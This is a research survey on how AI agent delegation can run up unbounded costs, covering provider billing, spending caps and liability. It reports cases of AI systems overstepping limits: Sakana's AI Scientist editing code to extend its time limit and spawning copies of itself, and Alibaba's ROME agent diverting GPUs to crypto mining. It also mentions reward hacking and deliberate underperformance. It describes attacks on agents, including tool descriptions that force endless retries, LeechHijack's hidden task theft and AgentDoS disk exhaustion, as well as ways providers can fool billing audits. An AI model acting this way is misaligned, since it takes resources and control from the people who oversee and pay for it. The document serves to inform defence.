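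To isolate the effect of keeping old replies, Zhang and colleagues ran 12 tasks on each of two providers under three policies: keeping old replies in full, deleting them, or replacing them with short summaries of the facts. On tasks padded with useless text, keeping the replies in full cost 21% to 36% more than the alternatives. Deletion saved money but made most tasks that needed earlier results fail, with only 2 in 12 succeeding on each provider. With summaries, 10 succeeded on one provider and 11 on the other.

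They also tested four limits that the agent's software checks before each model call, covering tokens, sudden prompt growth, tool calls and total cost. In replays of 41 recorded attacks, the limits stopped every attack at all three levels of strictness. In live tests, the limits stopped 23 of 25 attacked sessions, and a provider's limit on request size had already stopped the other two.

The growth check usually triggered first and raised a false alarm in only 2 of 1,050 honest cases. The other limits interrupted honest work more often. At the middle setting, the limit on tool calls interrupted all 60 honest workflows of eight to twelve steps. Applying it only when the prompt was also growing unusually fast removed those interruptions. In a separate test with only the cost limit switched on, agents completed 13 of 24 long tasks under a fixed cap of ten cents. They completed 22 when the software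 raised the cap to 13 and then 16 cents after verifying that the agent had reached a milestone.

Zhang and colleagues also searched 3,830 public repositories of code for MCP servers and the software that connects them. They found signs of at least one such safeguard in 71 repositories and of all four in none. This is weaker evidence about the agents themselves, and the paper proposes putting the limits in the agents' software.

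### Provoked retries

The retry loops in the previous section began with a permanent fault, such as a damaged record. An outsider can also create such a fault. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes an attack on agents that write code to operate their tools. In this attack, a tool's description requires a step that undoes the one before it, so any code that follows the description fails. The agent rewrites the code, follows the same description and fails again.

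The task never finishes, which makes this attack easier to notice than one that ends with a correct answer. The paper argues that agents that write code are more exposed because their software regenerates failed code automatically. With agents that make one tool call at a time, a person can intervene between attempts, but this protects the delegator only if someone is watching.

Attackers can also hide retries inside a task that succeeds. The malicious tools in *Beyond Max Tokens* and *Clawdrain* reject shortened lists and make the agent repeat the stage. Neither paper measures the cost of these retries separately, so it is unclear how much they add. *Clawdrain* gives call counts for only two successful runs, and neither run contained additional forced repeats.

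An agent's own attempts to recover can be expensive too. Claude's run at the most demanding setting, which involved trial and error and compacting the history, cost more than any other result in the paper and returned no correct answer.

### Unrelated work at the victim's expense

Some attackers may run up a victim's costs mainly to get work out of the agent. In *LeechHijack*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a tool that works normally until a trigger occurs, such as a certain word or a certain number of uses. It then fetches a task from the attacker's server and returns it to the agent in place of the expected result. The agent treats the task as part of its job. At the next call, the tool passes the agent's answer to the attacker and returns the result it had held back.

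The users' tasks came from GAIA and GPQA, which test general assistance and graduate-level science, and the stolen work consisted of exam questions from MMLU. The paper's headline success rate of 77.25% is the average for one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, across three agent set-ups and both sets of user tasks. It is the share of the attacker's questions answered correctly, and DeepSeek normally gets 87% of such questions right. The other models ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 76% for GPT-4o on GAIA.

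Each task an attacker made the agent answer used about 19% as many tokens as an ordinary request, largely because the agent had to reread its context. Token use varies by more than that between ordinary runs. With browser tools, an attacker could steal up to eight answers in a row before token use left its normal range. Some attacked groups used fewer tokens in total than those without an attack, because the extra task changed the agent's later steps. The loss per run is small, but a popular tool could steal answers from many users for a long time.

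With Pydantic-AI, one of the agents tested, success on the user's own task fell by 7 to 25 percentage points in six of seven groups of tasks. These results don't support the paper's description of the effect as negligible.

Two scanners that inspect tools before use failed to find the attack. One issued a single warning, a false alarm about arithmetic symbols in a calculator's description, and the other gave the same report for the benign and malicious versions. The researchers then had language models read the logs of finished runs, a check that comes after the victim has paid. When prompted to look for a hidden backdoor, the models caught 61% of the attacks on average and wrongly flagged 5% of clean runs. When prompted to look for off-task work in general, they caught nearly every attack but also flagged 81% of clean runs.

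### Filling memory and disk

Outsiders can also exhaust the resources of the computer that runs the agent. Luo, Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, consider a remote user who sends requests to an agent on a public website. Their testing tool, AgentDoS, searches the agent's code for places that store data and works out when the software deletes that data. It then uses a language model to write and refine requests until the agent stops responding.

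AgentDoS found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents. Fifteen of the flaws have received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for security vulnerabilities. In one agent, a 30-second timeout limited each download to about 300 megabytes, but the files stayed on the disk after the session ended. An attacker could fill the disk by opening one session after another because the software didn't limit the total. A limit on reply length likewise leaves total usage uncapped.

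An attacker can also nearly fill the disk, so that the next honest user triggers the failure and looks responsible. Luo and colleagues report that the makers of AutoGPT, one of the affected agents, responded by limiting downloads to 100 megabytes each and one gigabyte per run, and by deleting the files afterwards.

The tests gave each agent the minimum hardware it required, which makes its resources easier to exhaust, and they measured outages, not cost. An operator whose cloud storage expands automatically might get a larger bill instead of an outage.

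### Comparing the factors

The headline factors measure different things. The last column of this table gives the nearest available figure for the growth of the whole bill.

| Study | Headline factor | What it compares | Nearest figure for the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Persistent Billable State* | 14,293 | A session's input with its own first call | About 59 (average cost) |
| Zhou and colleagues | 658 | Output tokens with dishonest and honest servers | About 50 (the worked example above) |
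| Yu and colleagues | 93.9 | App requests with and without the attack | 8.7 (median for tokens) |
| Dong and colleagues | 16.4 | Input tokens with those of an ordinary request | 2.8 to 14.8 (list prices) |
| *LeechHijack* | 1.2 | Tokens with and without one stolen task | 1.2 |

Even the last column cannot be used to rank the attacks, because the models, tasks and run limits differ. The same attack can also give different results. *Persistent Billable State* quotes a factor of six to seven from the March 2026 version of *Clawdrain*, but the revised version reports factors from 2.7 to 16.4, depending on the model and the setting. A low factor can still mean a large loss if the ordinary task is expensive. In the *Clawdrain* test, Claude's factor was less than a third of Gemini's, but the attack added 82 cents to the bill for Claude and only 27 cents to the bill for Gemini.

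### Cases outside research

These experiments ran on the researchers' own systems and accounts, so they do not show that anyone has attacked a paying victim this way. People steal model computing by other means. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent Hijacking Exposed AI Backends to Power Offensive Operations* describes an outsider who connected to an exposed model server on 19 March 2026 and sent it definitions of 150 hacking tools for the model to use. With direct access to the server, the outsider didn't need to influence what anyone's agent read.

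The lack of confirmed cases is hard to interpret because a victim may not recognise an attack. The victim would see correct answers and a higher invoice than usual, which an accidental loop would explain just as well. Mandiant traced its $50,000 case to a corrupted database record, and an outsider able to write to such a database could have planted one.

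## When the delegatee gains from using more

A delegatee that charges by usage earns money from every extra token, including those produced by a retry loop or an outsider's attack. If it charges *p* per token, spends *c* to produce one, and uses *x* more tokens than the task needs, its profit rises by (*p* − *c*)*x*. At Claude Fable 5.2's output price of $40 per million tokens and an assumed cost of $10 per million, 100,000 unnecessary tokens add $4 to the delegator's bill and $3 to the delegatee's profit. The delegator sees the total bill but cannot tell how much of the usage was necessary.

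Economists call this moral hazard, the incentive to act carelessly or wastefully when someone else pays and cannot see the action. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to companies that sell access to language models. The provider can observe every step of the computation, but the customer sees only what the provider returns. In standard contract theory, the party that pays designs the contract to keep the other party honest. Here the provider sets the price terms, and the customer has little leverage.

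Any incentive to use more tokens lies with whoever receives the payment, and the agent gets no share of the fee. An operator that charges a flat subscription and pays for its own model calls gains by using fewer tokens.

### Unnecessary work and work not done

Agent work is a credence good, a service whose buyer cannot judge, even afterwards, how much of it was necessary. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973. For example, a driver whose car runs well again after a repair doesn't know whether it needed a new gearbox. A dishonest garage can replace a sound gearbox, which economists call overtreatment, or bill for a replacement it never made, which they call overcharging.

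Suppose a task needs 200,000 output tokens, at the price and cost above, and the delegatee bills for 500,000.

| | Tokens produced | Tokens billed | Bill | Cost to delegatee | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 200,000 | 200,000 | $8 | $2 | $6 |
| Unnecessary work | 500,000 | 500,000 | $20 | $5 | $15 |
| Work not done | 200,000 | 500,000 | $20 | $2 | $18 |

The delegator loses $12 either way. Billing for work not done earns the delegatee $3 more, because it doesn't have to produce the other 300,000 tokens. It is also riskier, since the bill contradicts the provider's records, which an employee could leak or a court could demand. A delegatee that does unnecessary work can account for every token and defend the extra steps as careful work. An accurate token count therefore rules out overcharging but not overtreatment, which can be detected only if someone judges what the task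 needed.

### Doing more than the task needs

A provider can do unnecessary work openly. Many models can use more or less computation on a question, for example by reasoning at length before answering or by producing several answers and choosing one. Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Games*, model a market in which providers choose how much computation to use, and customers pay for it. Their opening example has two providers, each charging 25% more than its costs, and a customer who values each percentage point of accuracy at two cents.

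The first provider can reach 70% accuracy at a cost of 25 cents or 90% at a cost of $1. At 70%, the customer pays about 31 cents for accuracy worth $1.40, a net value of $1.09, and the provider makes a profit of six cents. At 90%, the customer pays $1.25 for accuracy worth $1.80, a net value of 55 cents, and the provider makes 25 cents. The second provider offers a net value of at most about 38 cents, so the customer stays with the first provider in either case. The first provider therefore chooses 90% and quadruples its profit, although the extra computation costs 75 cents and is worth only 40 cents to the customer.

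Nobody in this example lies, and the customer knows the price and accuracy of every option. The waste occurs because the rival is too weak to force the first provider to use the low setting. If the rival offered a net value of 60 cents, the first provider would lose the customer by using the high setting. Competition can therefore limit unnecessary work, but the paper proves that it does not generally eliminate the waste. In experiments with open models on mathematics, science and open-ended questions, the market was up to 19% less efficient than the best choice of settings. As a remedy, the paper proposes an auction in which providers bid on both price and expected quality.

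Providers could also lengthen replies secretly. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of doing this, from hidden instructions to further training, on four open models. The provider runs the advertised model and counts its tokens correctly, but the customer doesn't know it has altered the process. On 500 multiple-choice questions, every method lengthened the average reply more than tenfold on every model, and the largest increase was 720-fold. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on average.

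These factors partly reflect how short the normal replies were. The researchers limited replies to 4,096 tokens, so a factor of 720 is possible only if the normal reply averaged fewer than six tokens. An agent that already writes long replies has less room to lengthen them. The further-trained models produced the longest replies, but their manipulation was also easier to notice. A language model acting as judge rated only 25% of their replies as natural, compared with 97% when the provider added a hidden instruction instead.

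The hidden instruction told the model to check its answer from several perspectives, and it raised average accuracy from 77.9% to 79.8%. A developer might add the same instruction in good faith. Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed change that increases billed output as an attack, even if the provider says the aim was better answers. That definition protects the customer's right to choose, but it also covers changes made without any intent to overcharge.

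Their test for secret lengthening relies on a pattern they found in all five methods. Once one change has lengthened a reply, another adds much less, because the first has already made the model unlikely to stop early. A customer can therefore send each question twice, once as written and once with a request for step-by-step reasoning. An ordinary reply should grow considerably, while a reply that the provider has already lengthened should grow little. The test uses 20 questions and gives each a score:

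- 0 if the request lengthens the reply by more than 60%
- 1 if the reply grows by 60% or less
- 2 if it does not grow at all

It flags a service if the three highest scores add up to 3 or more. In the laboratory, its average detection rate was 85.1% across providers that altered from none to all of their replies. False alarms averaged less than 2% for each type of system prompt tested, though they reached 7.3% for one model given a plain instruction to be helpful.

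Chen and colleagues then tested 15 commercial services that sell access to GPT models and flagged seven. They say this does not prove that any provider inflated its replies on purpose. The scores are another reason for caution, because six of the seven services scored exactly 3, which a service can reach if three replies out of 20 grow by 60% or less. All four services selling the older GPT-4o mini scored 0, while the seven flagged services sold newer models. The researchers had set the 60% threshold using other, open models. If a newer GPT model already explains its steps, the extra request would add little even at an honest service. Services that advertised the same model sometimes got different results, which this cannot explain, but with one short test per service the difference could be chance.

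### Billing for tokens that the model did not produce

A provider can overcharge without changing a word of the reply, because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* describes a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens ("Dam" and "ascus"). The provider could report four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus") and double the charge. At about four characters per token, reporting each character as its own token would roughly quadruple the bill.

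Competition can make this worse. A dishonest provider could advertise half its rival's price per token and report twice as many tokens. It would earn as much per reply as the rival and attract more customers, because customers compare advertised prices.

Artola Velasco and colleagues consider requiring providers to publish the probability of each token. Models often choose only from the most likely next tokens, so an unlikely split of the text into tokens would expose a false report. Finding the longest plausible split is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a fast method that works in every case, but a provider can overcharge without finding the longest split. On a small Llama model, a simple search found splits that passed the check and let the provider overcharge by up to 11.2%, which brought in more than the search cost. In that test, the model chose each token from the smallest group with a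 combined probability of at least 99%. With a 90% cut-off, the maximum overcharge fell to 0.28%. Both tests used more randomness than usual, as a service might for creative writing.

The paper also shows that charging by the character removes the incentive to report a false split. A provider gains nothing from a false split only if every split of the same text costs the same. If the bill is a sum of token prices, each token must therefore cost as much as its characters do separately, and a uniform price per character meets this condition. A provider that charges $40 per million tokens, with an average of four characters per token, could charge $10 per million characters and keep the same average profit margin, though the margin on individual replies would vary.

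A price per character removes the incentive to misreport how the text was split into tokens, but not the incentive to write a longer reply. The customer must also be able to count the characters, which isn't possible when the reasoning is hidden. Many models produce reasoning tokens before they answer, and providers bill for these tokens but often withhold the text or return only a summary. Providers have reasons besides billing to withhold it, since the full text could help competitors train similar models, make safety measures easier to attack, or reveal private information.

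Hidden reasoning can make up most of a bill. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) cites a test of OpenAI's o3 model that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. Hidden reasoning accounted for more than 60% of that cost. If a provider overstated the hidden part by 30%, the customer would be overcharged by more than $12,000. This example is hypothetical and is not an accusation that OpenAI misreported its token use.

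### Audits that depend on the provider's evidence

Researchers have proposed several ways to check token counts from outside. The 2025 paper on hidden tokens introduces PALACE, which estimates the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and answer, so that an auditor can compare the estimate with the bill. CoIn checks whether samples of the hidden reasoning are related in meaning to the answer. For visible text, *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) proposes a statistical test in which an auditor queries a provider repeatedly and gathers evidence that its counts are too high. In experiments, the test detected dishonest providers within about 70 replies, with a chance below 5% of flagging an honest one.

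Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, tested all three methods against providers that knew how the audits worked. A simulated provider passed while it overstated its counts by the following amounts:

| Audit | What it checks | Overstatement that passed |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Whether the reasoning relates to the answer | 1,469% on average |
| PALACE | Whether the count fits an estimate | 247% on average |
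| Statistical test | Whether counts are too high over many replies | 50.85% in total |

At the first rate, an honest bill of $100 becomes $1,569. The figure for PALACE measures how far a provider could raise the auditor's own estimate when the provider also supplied the auditor's training data. A provider that altered only its answers could raise the estimate by about 30%.

The provider controls the evidence in each case. Reasoning that the model never produced can still relate closely to the answer, and an estimate can only show that a length is plausible. The result for the statistical test is harder to reconcile with the original paper, whose guarantee of detection holds however a provider misreports. Hoque and colleagues found that the method used to estimate honest counts was biased upwards on ordinary reasoning text, so honest providers appear to undercharge. A dishonest provider can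 therefore overstate its counts somewhat without being detected. It can also offset large overstatements on a few requests by reporting slightly too few tokens on most others.

Tighter checks blocked the simplest of these strategies but not the adapted versions. Hoque and colleagues conclude that reliable billing needs evidence that the provider cannot alter. One option is a meter on protected hardware that counts tokens and signs a receipt. This would verify the count for visible text. For hidden reasoning, however, a provider could feed the meter text that the model never produced, so the receipt would have to cover the whole computation, perhaps with a cryptographic proof. Another option is for a third party to run the model again. The researchers did not build either remedy, and they expect cost at scale to be a problem.

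Even with a perfect meter, the bill would include unnecessary work. Hoque and colleagues exclude such work from their study because they consider reasoning that a model actually performed a matter of efficiency, not honesty.

### What real bills show

These experiments show that a provider could overbill deliberately, but none shows that a real provider has done so. Studies of actual invoices have found discrepancies but have not established their cause.

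In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined ten companies that resell access to models from several developers. They held the same 25-turn conversation with each service five times and compared the charges with the published rates. For GPT-4o, eight of the ten charged the expected amount. One charged 7.6% more, and another charged $11.09 instead of $6.81, or 62.8% more. The second reseller's token counts were similar to those at other services, so inflated counts did not cause its high bill. The cause could have been an outdated price list, an undisclosed fee or deliberate overcharging.

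One of the resellers with a correct bill reported about 365,000 output tokens, compared with 201,000 when the researchers used OpenAI directly. The check multiplied the reported tokens by the published rates, so any bill consistent with its own token count would pass. The extra tokens may have come from longer replies, a different model or a false count.

Vaudit, a startup that audits AI bills, reports errors on a larger scale. According to Business Today's *Anthropic, OpenAI customers overbilled by $1.7 million due to billing errors*, which relays a report by The Information, Vaudit reviewed $34 million of AI invoices from 60 companies between March and June 2026 and found $1.7 million in overcharges, or 5%, mostly for Claude Code. Anthropic and OpenAI denied that billing errors were occurring, though Vaudit says that providers refunded about 80% of the charges that customers disputed. Vaudit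 has an interest in finding errors because it sells these audits, and it acknowledged that it could not independently verify the invoices.

The Information's reporter suggested that some of the charges came from agents that kept retrying a failed task without the customer noticing. If so, the provider did the work and counted it correctly, and the overrun was an accident. But the provider would still have profited from it, and providers that profit from retry loops have less reason to stop them.

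### Agents that take more than they received

An agent can also exceed its allowance when nobody earns a fee from the extra use. In 2024 Sakana AI reported this behaviour in its AI Scientist, a system that designs and runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about the results. When an experiment exceeded the researchers' time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, its code kept launching new copies of itself until someone intervened.

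It is fairly clear why the system tried to extend the limit. The researchers had asked for finished experiments and let the system edit and run code with little isolation. A longer limit would have helped with the assigned task, and changing a number is easier than speeding up a program. The edit was deliberate in the narrow sense that its only purpose was to get more time, but that does not show that the system understood the limit as the researchers' decision about what the experiment was worth.

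Researchers at Alibaba reported that ROME, an agent model they were training, opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted graphics processors from training to mining cryptocurrency, without being instructed to do either. The company's firewall had flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the researchers first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. When the warnings recurred, they matched them to periods when the agent was using tools and running code.

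The Alibaba team described this as a side effect of letting the agent use tools freely during reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries different actions and receives rewards for success. That is their interpretation of the logs, and it doesn't explain how mining would have helped the agent earn a reward. The diversion took computing power from the company whether or not the agent had anything like a motive.

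Tomašev and colleagues offer a general explanation that fits the Sakana case better than the Alibaba one. They think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but developers often give them an imperfect objective. An agent may then exploit a loophole to score well while defeating the developer's purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. If the objective rewards a finished experiment and doesn't penalize the time taken, extending the time limit is such a loophole. They add that models have pursued hidden aims in controlled tests, for instance by deliberately underperforming, so the absence of a hidden agenda isn't guaranteed.

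### Waste as the purpose

A hostile delegatee is the only kind for which waste is the goal. It might belong to a competitor or to someone with a grudge. Suppose it values each dollar the delegator loses at *h* dollars. Its gain from each unnecessary token is then

(*p* − *c*) + *hp*

Setting the price equal to the delegatee's cost removes the profit from padding the work. This deters a delegatee that wants only money, for which *h* is zero, but it may not deter a hostile one, which still gains *hp*. At $40 per million tokens, a competitor that values each dollar of the delegator's loss at ten cents gains $4 from every million tokens wasted, so it would continue even if it lost up to $4 per million on the work.

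Under metered billing, the delegator also funds the attack. It pays *p* for each wasted token, which covers the delegatee's costs whenever *p* is at least *c*. If the delegatee uses the delegator's account with a model provider, the delegatee's costs are close to zero. If the delegatee charged a fixed fee and used its own account, it would have to pay for the tokens itself, though it could still waste the delegator's time or fill shared servers with requests.

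Tomašev and colleagues present this delegatee as a hypothetical threat to prepare for. They expect conflicting motives to become more common as agents begin to hire agents that work for other people and organisations, whose aims the delegator doesn't know. A competent saboteur would have good reason to disguise its waste as a retry loop or excessive care, because the delegator would then be more likely to pay the bill and hire it again.

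## Why the delegator's loss has no ceiling by default

An accidental loop, an outsider's attack and a dishonest delegatee all cost the delegator money until something stops the spending. Under metered billing, often nothing does, because the provider charges for however much work the agent uses. Usage figures arrive minutes or hours after the spending, and an overrun usually triggers just an automatic email. If the account draws on a prepaid balance, the provider may refill it from the delegator's card without asking again.

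The agent also holds the delegator's keys. A provider that receives a request with a valid key cannot tell whether the account holder wants the work done, so the agent can spend as if it were the delegator. The agent may even decide what else can run on the account. Help Net Security's *AWS's new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* (2026) describes a test in which a coding agent set up three connected cloud services, including their access permissions, without the customer writing any rules.

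### Loss with and without a cap

Suppose an agent overspends at a steady rate *r*, and *T* is the time from the start of the overrun until someone stops it. The loss is

*L* = *rT*

*T* includes the delay before the spending appears in the usage data, the time until a person reads the data, and the time it takes to stop the agent. Nothing in the arrangement limits how long the data can go unread. The accounting agent that looped on a corrupted record spent roughly $50,000 an hour, and at that rate a loop that ran through an eight-hour night would cost $400,000. An agent that wastes $5 an hour would cost $40 over the same night.

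A cap *C* blocks new requests once the recorded spending reaches it. If the block takes effect after a delay *δ*, and the calls already under way cost *q*, the loss is at most

*C* + *rδ* + *q*

At $833 a minute, a ten-minute delay adds about $8,300 to the loss. A delegator with a $1,000 cap could therefore lose about $9,300, plus the calls under way. Lowering the cap to $100 would save $900, while shortening the delay to one minute would save $7,500. The cap matters more than the delay for an agent that spends slowly.

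Calls already in progress can also be expensive. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* explains that the company's gateway, which passes customers' requests to model providers, records each request's cost only when the request is complete. A burst of requests can therefore exceed the limit through the same race condition that affects sub-agents sharing a budget. If a thousand sub-agents had each just sent 100,000 uncached tokens to Claude Fable 5.2, the input alone would cost $800.

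This bound holds only if the cap stays in place and covers everything the agent can buy, including rented servers like those in the DN42 case. An agent with an administrator's credentials might be able to raise the cap, much as Sakana's AI Scientist tried to extend its own time limit.

### Controls that warn and controls that stop

OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which send a notification while requests continue, from hard limits, which make further requests fail with an error. Entering a monthly amount blocks no requests until the customer also turns on enforcement. OpenAI warns that enforcement is not instantaneous and that spending can slightly exceed the limit, but does not say how long the delay is.

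Hard limits have not always been available. A post in OpenAI's user forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes earlier documentation, under which a project budget "does not enforce a hard cap on spending". In another thread, *Project limits not being respected*, a user reports that OpenAI's support staff confirmed that project limits had changed from hard limits to notifications. A customer who relied on the hard limits would have lost that protection without changing any settings.

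By default, Anthropic caps monthly spending at $500, $1,000 or $200,000 for customers in its three standard tiers, according to its *Rate limits* page. Large customers with custom terms have no monthly cap. Customers can set a lower limit for the whole organisation or for a workspace, a subdivision of the account. A limit on the default workspace may not count or stop some usage, including sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents, but the organisation's limit covers them. The page does not specify any delay between reaching a limit and its enforcement.

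Google also sets caps by tier for its Gemini models, from $250 a month for new paying customers to $100,000 or more. Customers can add a lower cap for each project. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* puts the enforcement delay at about ten minutes and says users are responsible for any excess spending during that time. Google's *Billing* adds that long-running tasks, including agent sessions, may exceed the project cap.

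In *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that a project with a €600 limit reached €1,006.55 in May 2026, a larger excess than expected. If the whole excess came from a ten-minute delay, the project was spending about €41 a minute. The post is the user's own account and does not establish the cause.

Google Cloud has a separate system, described in *Manage spend cap budgets*, that lets customers choose between a budget that only sends alerts and one that pauses a service. Each cap covers one service in one project, and only four services are eligible. When a cap pauses a service, requests already under way still finish, charges for rented servers and storage continue, and the customer pays for any spending above the cap. If someone lifts a cap, it does not trigger again that month unless they also raise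 the amount. Google estimates costs at list price to enforce caps faster, because actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear in reports.

AWS updates the data behind its Budgets service at most three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart. At $50,000 an hour, an overrun that began just after an update could cost $400,000 to $600,000 before the next one. Customers can attach an automatic action to a budget, such as a rule that blocks creating new resources, but the action depends on the same data.

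AWS also offers Cost Anomaly Detection, which uses machine learning to look for unusual spending. *Bedrock and a hard place* (Speed, 2026) describes a customer who ran up $30,141.33 in April 2026 using Claude through Bedrock, AWS's service for using models from several developers. The customer had set alerts for anomalies of at least $100 and 40%. In August, AWS (2026) announced that it had extended the detection to models from other developers, including Claude, so a gap in coverage may explain the April bill.

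As of mid-2026, Bedrock had no built-in spending cap for individual users, according to AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock*, which explains how to build one. One version costs $3.50 a month and has a delay of about an hour, while a nearly immediate one costs $15.50. At the accounting agent's rate, the cheaper version's delay could add $50,000 to a single overrun.

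AWS has since introduced two stronger controls, both with limited availability. In August 2026 it began offering some new customers a monthly spend limit that pauses a whole project. AWS describes this limit as the most a customer will pay before tax, and refers to usage that it did not charge for after a pause, so it seems to absorb at least some of the excess, unlike Google. But the pause stops the customer's other work in the project, and AWS deletes the project's data if the customer takes no action for 90 days.

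The other control, Bedrock Gateway, gives each user, group or application a dollar budget. In *AWS re:Invent*, Goldstuck quotes AWS chief executive Matt Garman as saying the gateway enforces the budget before a request reaches the model. Valora Analitik's *AWS amplía su alianza con OpenAI y presenta el modelo Ergo* (2026) reports that the per-user limits are still in a closed trial.

| Control | Effect at the limit | Stated delay | Who owes the excess |
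|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alert | Notification only | None given | Customer |
| OpenAI hard limit | Requests fail | "Not instantaneous" | Counts as customer's spending |
| Anthropic tier cap or customer's limit | Requests fail | None given | Not stated |
| Google project cap for Gemini | Requests fail | About 10 minutes | Customer |
| Google Cloud alerts-only budget | Notification only | Costs may take over 24 hours to appear | Customer |
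| Google Cloud spend cap | New use of one service stops | "Isn't instantaneous" | Customer |
| AWS Budgets | Notification, plus any action the customer adds | 8–12 hours between updates | Customer |
| AWS project spend limit | Whole project stops | None given | Apparently AWS, at least in part |

Cost data can also be wrong. iTnews' *Shocked AWS customers receive astronomical bill estimates* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a pricing error caused AWS's billing software to show customers estimated bills of billions of dollars or more. AWS said the estimates did not reflect actual charges. An automatic cap that used those estimates would have cut off customers who had spent almost nothing.

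### Prepaid balances that refill themselves

Paying in advance limits the delegator's loss, but the loss can still exceed the balance. A customer with $50 in credit who does not allow refills can lose the $50 plus whatever the agent uses before the provider cuts it off. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* warns customers not to rely on the balance as an immediate cutoff. OpenAI records the extra usage as a negative balance and deducts it from the next purchase, as Google does for Gemini.

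Automatic refills without a monthly limit remove the ceiling. OpenAI switches refills on by default when a new customer sets up billing, and the monthly limit is optional. Gemini customers have to switch refills on themselves, though Google recommends this to avoid interruptions. If the balance is *B* and the customer limits refills to *M* a month, the agent can spend at most *B* + *M* that month, plus any excess caused by a delay. Without that limit, the provider keeps charging the card as long as the agent works and the card issuer approves the payments.

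In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, describes asking OpenAI's Codex to revive an old project before a two-week trip to Europe. The agent repeatedly reviewed the same data on a computer at home, which Albergotti rarely checked because of poor internet connections. Albergotti had never limited the account refills. OpenAI charged $5 at a time, which was small enough to overlook, but on some days it did so more than 20 times, for a total of over $100. The bill came to just under $500, and OpenAI gave no refund.

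Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, found that a weekend of coding with Claude had cost $1,000, according to Mint, which relays an interview with Fortune. His account refilled in steps of $1,000. He blamed some of his spending on agents drifting from the task. Many of Maxio's employees had spending limits and needed approval to exceed them, but Jenkins did not.

The size of each refill affects how soon a customer notices the spending. A $1,000 charge stands out on a card statement, but by then the customer has already bought $1,000 of credit, which providers generally don't refund. Smaller refills waste less if the customer checks the card every day.

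Spending on subscription credits can become open-ended in the same way. Anthropic says extra usage on Claude plans continues until the subscriber reaches a monthly spend limit or, if automatic refills are off, runs out of credit. On seat-based Enterprise plans, Anthropic bills extra usage at the end of the month.

### How firms reacted in 2026

Uber had encouraged its staff to use AI as much as possible and ranked them by usage. In April 2026 its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the company had spent its annual AI budget in four months. Uber then set each employee a separate limit of $1,500 of tokens a month for each AI coding tool, as a spokesperson confirmed in Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). The American Bazaar reports that employees can track their usage on a dashboard and exceed the cap with permission.

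The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculates that this policy lets an engineer who uses two tools spend at most $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package for Uber's software engineers in the United States. The limit works well against a runaway loop by a single employee. If Uber enforced it without delay, an agent spending $50,000 an hour would reach it in less than two minutes. The limit does much less to control the company's total spending, since a thousand engineers with two tools each could still spend $3 million a month.

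Other firms had similar problems. Ramp, a corporate card company, estimated that its clients' AI spending had grown 13-fold in a year, according to Mint. The 1% of clients that spent the most per employee averaged about $7,450 per person per month, compared with $11 for the median client, so the problem was concentrated in a few firms. Meta and Amazon scrapped their internal rankings of AI use. Many firms moved routine work to cheaper models, which lowers the spending rate *r* but does not stop a loop. Some software vendors began to charge by results.

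Some customers delayed or changed their projects instead. Garman said he had seen companies pause promising agent deployments because they could not be confident about costs. ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (2026) cites a survey by the data company Cloudera in which 89% of firms had scaled back or redesigned AI projects over cost. AWS and Cloudera both sell products for managing AI, so they have an interest in describing cost as a problem their customers need to solve.

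### Who is legally bound by an agent's spending

The provider's terms usually determine who pays for model and cloud charges. An older AWS customer agreement makes the customer responsible for all activities under its account, except to the extent that AWS's own breach caused them. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to such terms, shows that AWS's August 2026 version also makes a project owner responsible for the conduct of users it invites. Under terms like these, the provider does not have to prove that the customer approved a particular request.

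Purchases from other sellers raise the question of whether the agent had authority to buy. In agency law, an agent's act binds the principal if the agent had actual or apparent authority. Actual authority covers what the principal allowed the agent to do. Apparent authority covers what an outsider reasonably believes the agent may do because of the principal's conduct. Suppose a company appoints a buyer and privately forbids orders above $500. It may still have to honour a $5,000 order placed with a supplier who had no reason to know of the limit. The company can seek compensation from the buyer.

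This framework only partly fits AI agents, because a program is not a legal person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. A delegator therefore cannot recover an overrun from the program, and needs a claim against the company that made or ran it. A company that takes on the task can be a legal agent. But if it works as an independent contractor and buys supplies in its own name, its suppliers must normally seek payment from it rather than from the delegator.

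Laws on electronic contracts generally do not require a person to approve each deal. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises such contracts if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

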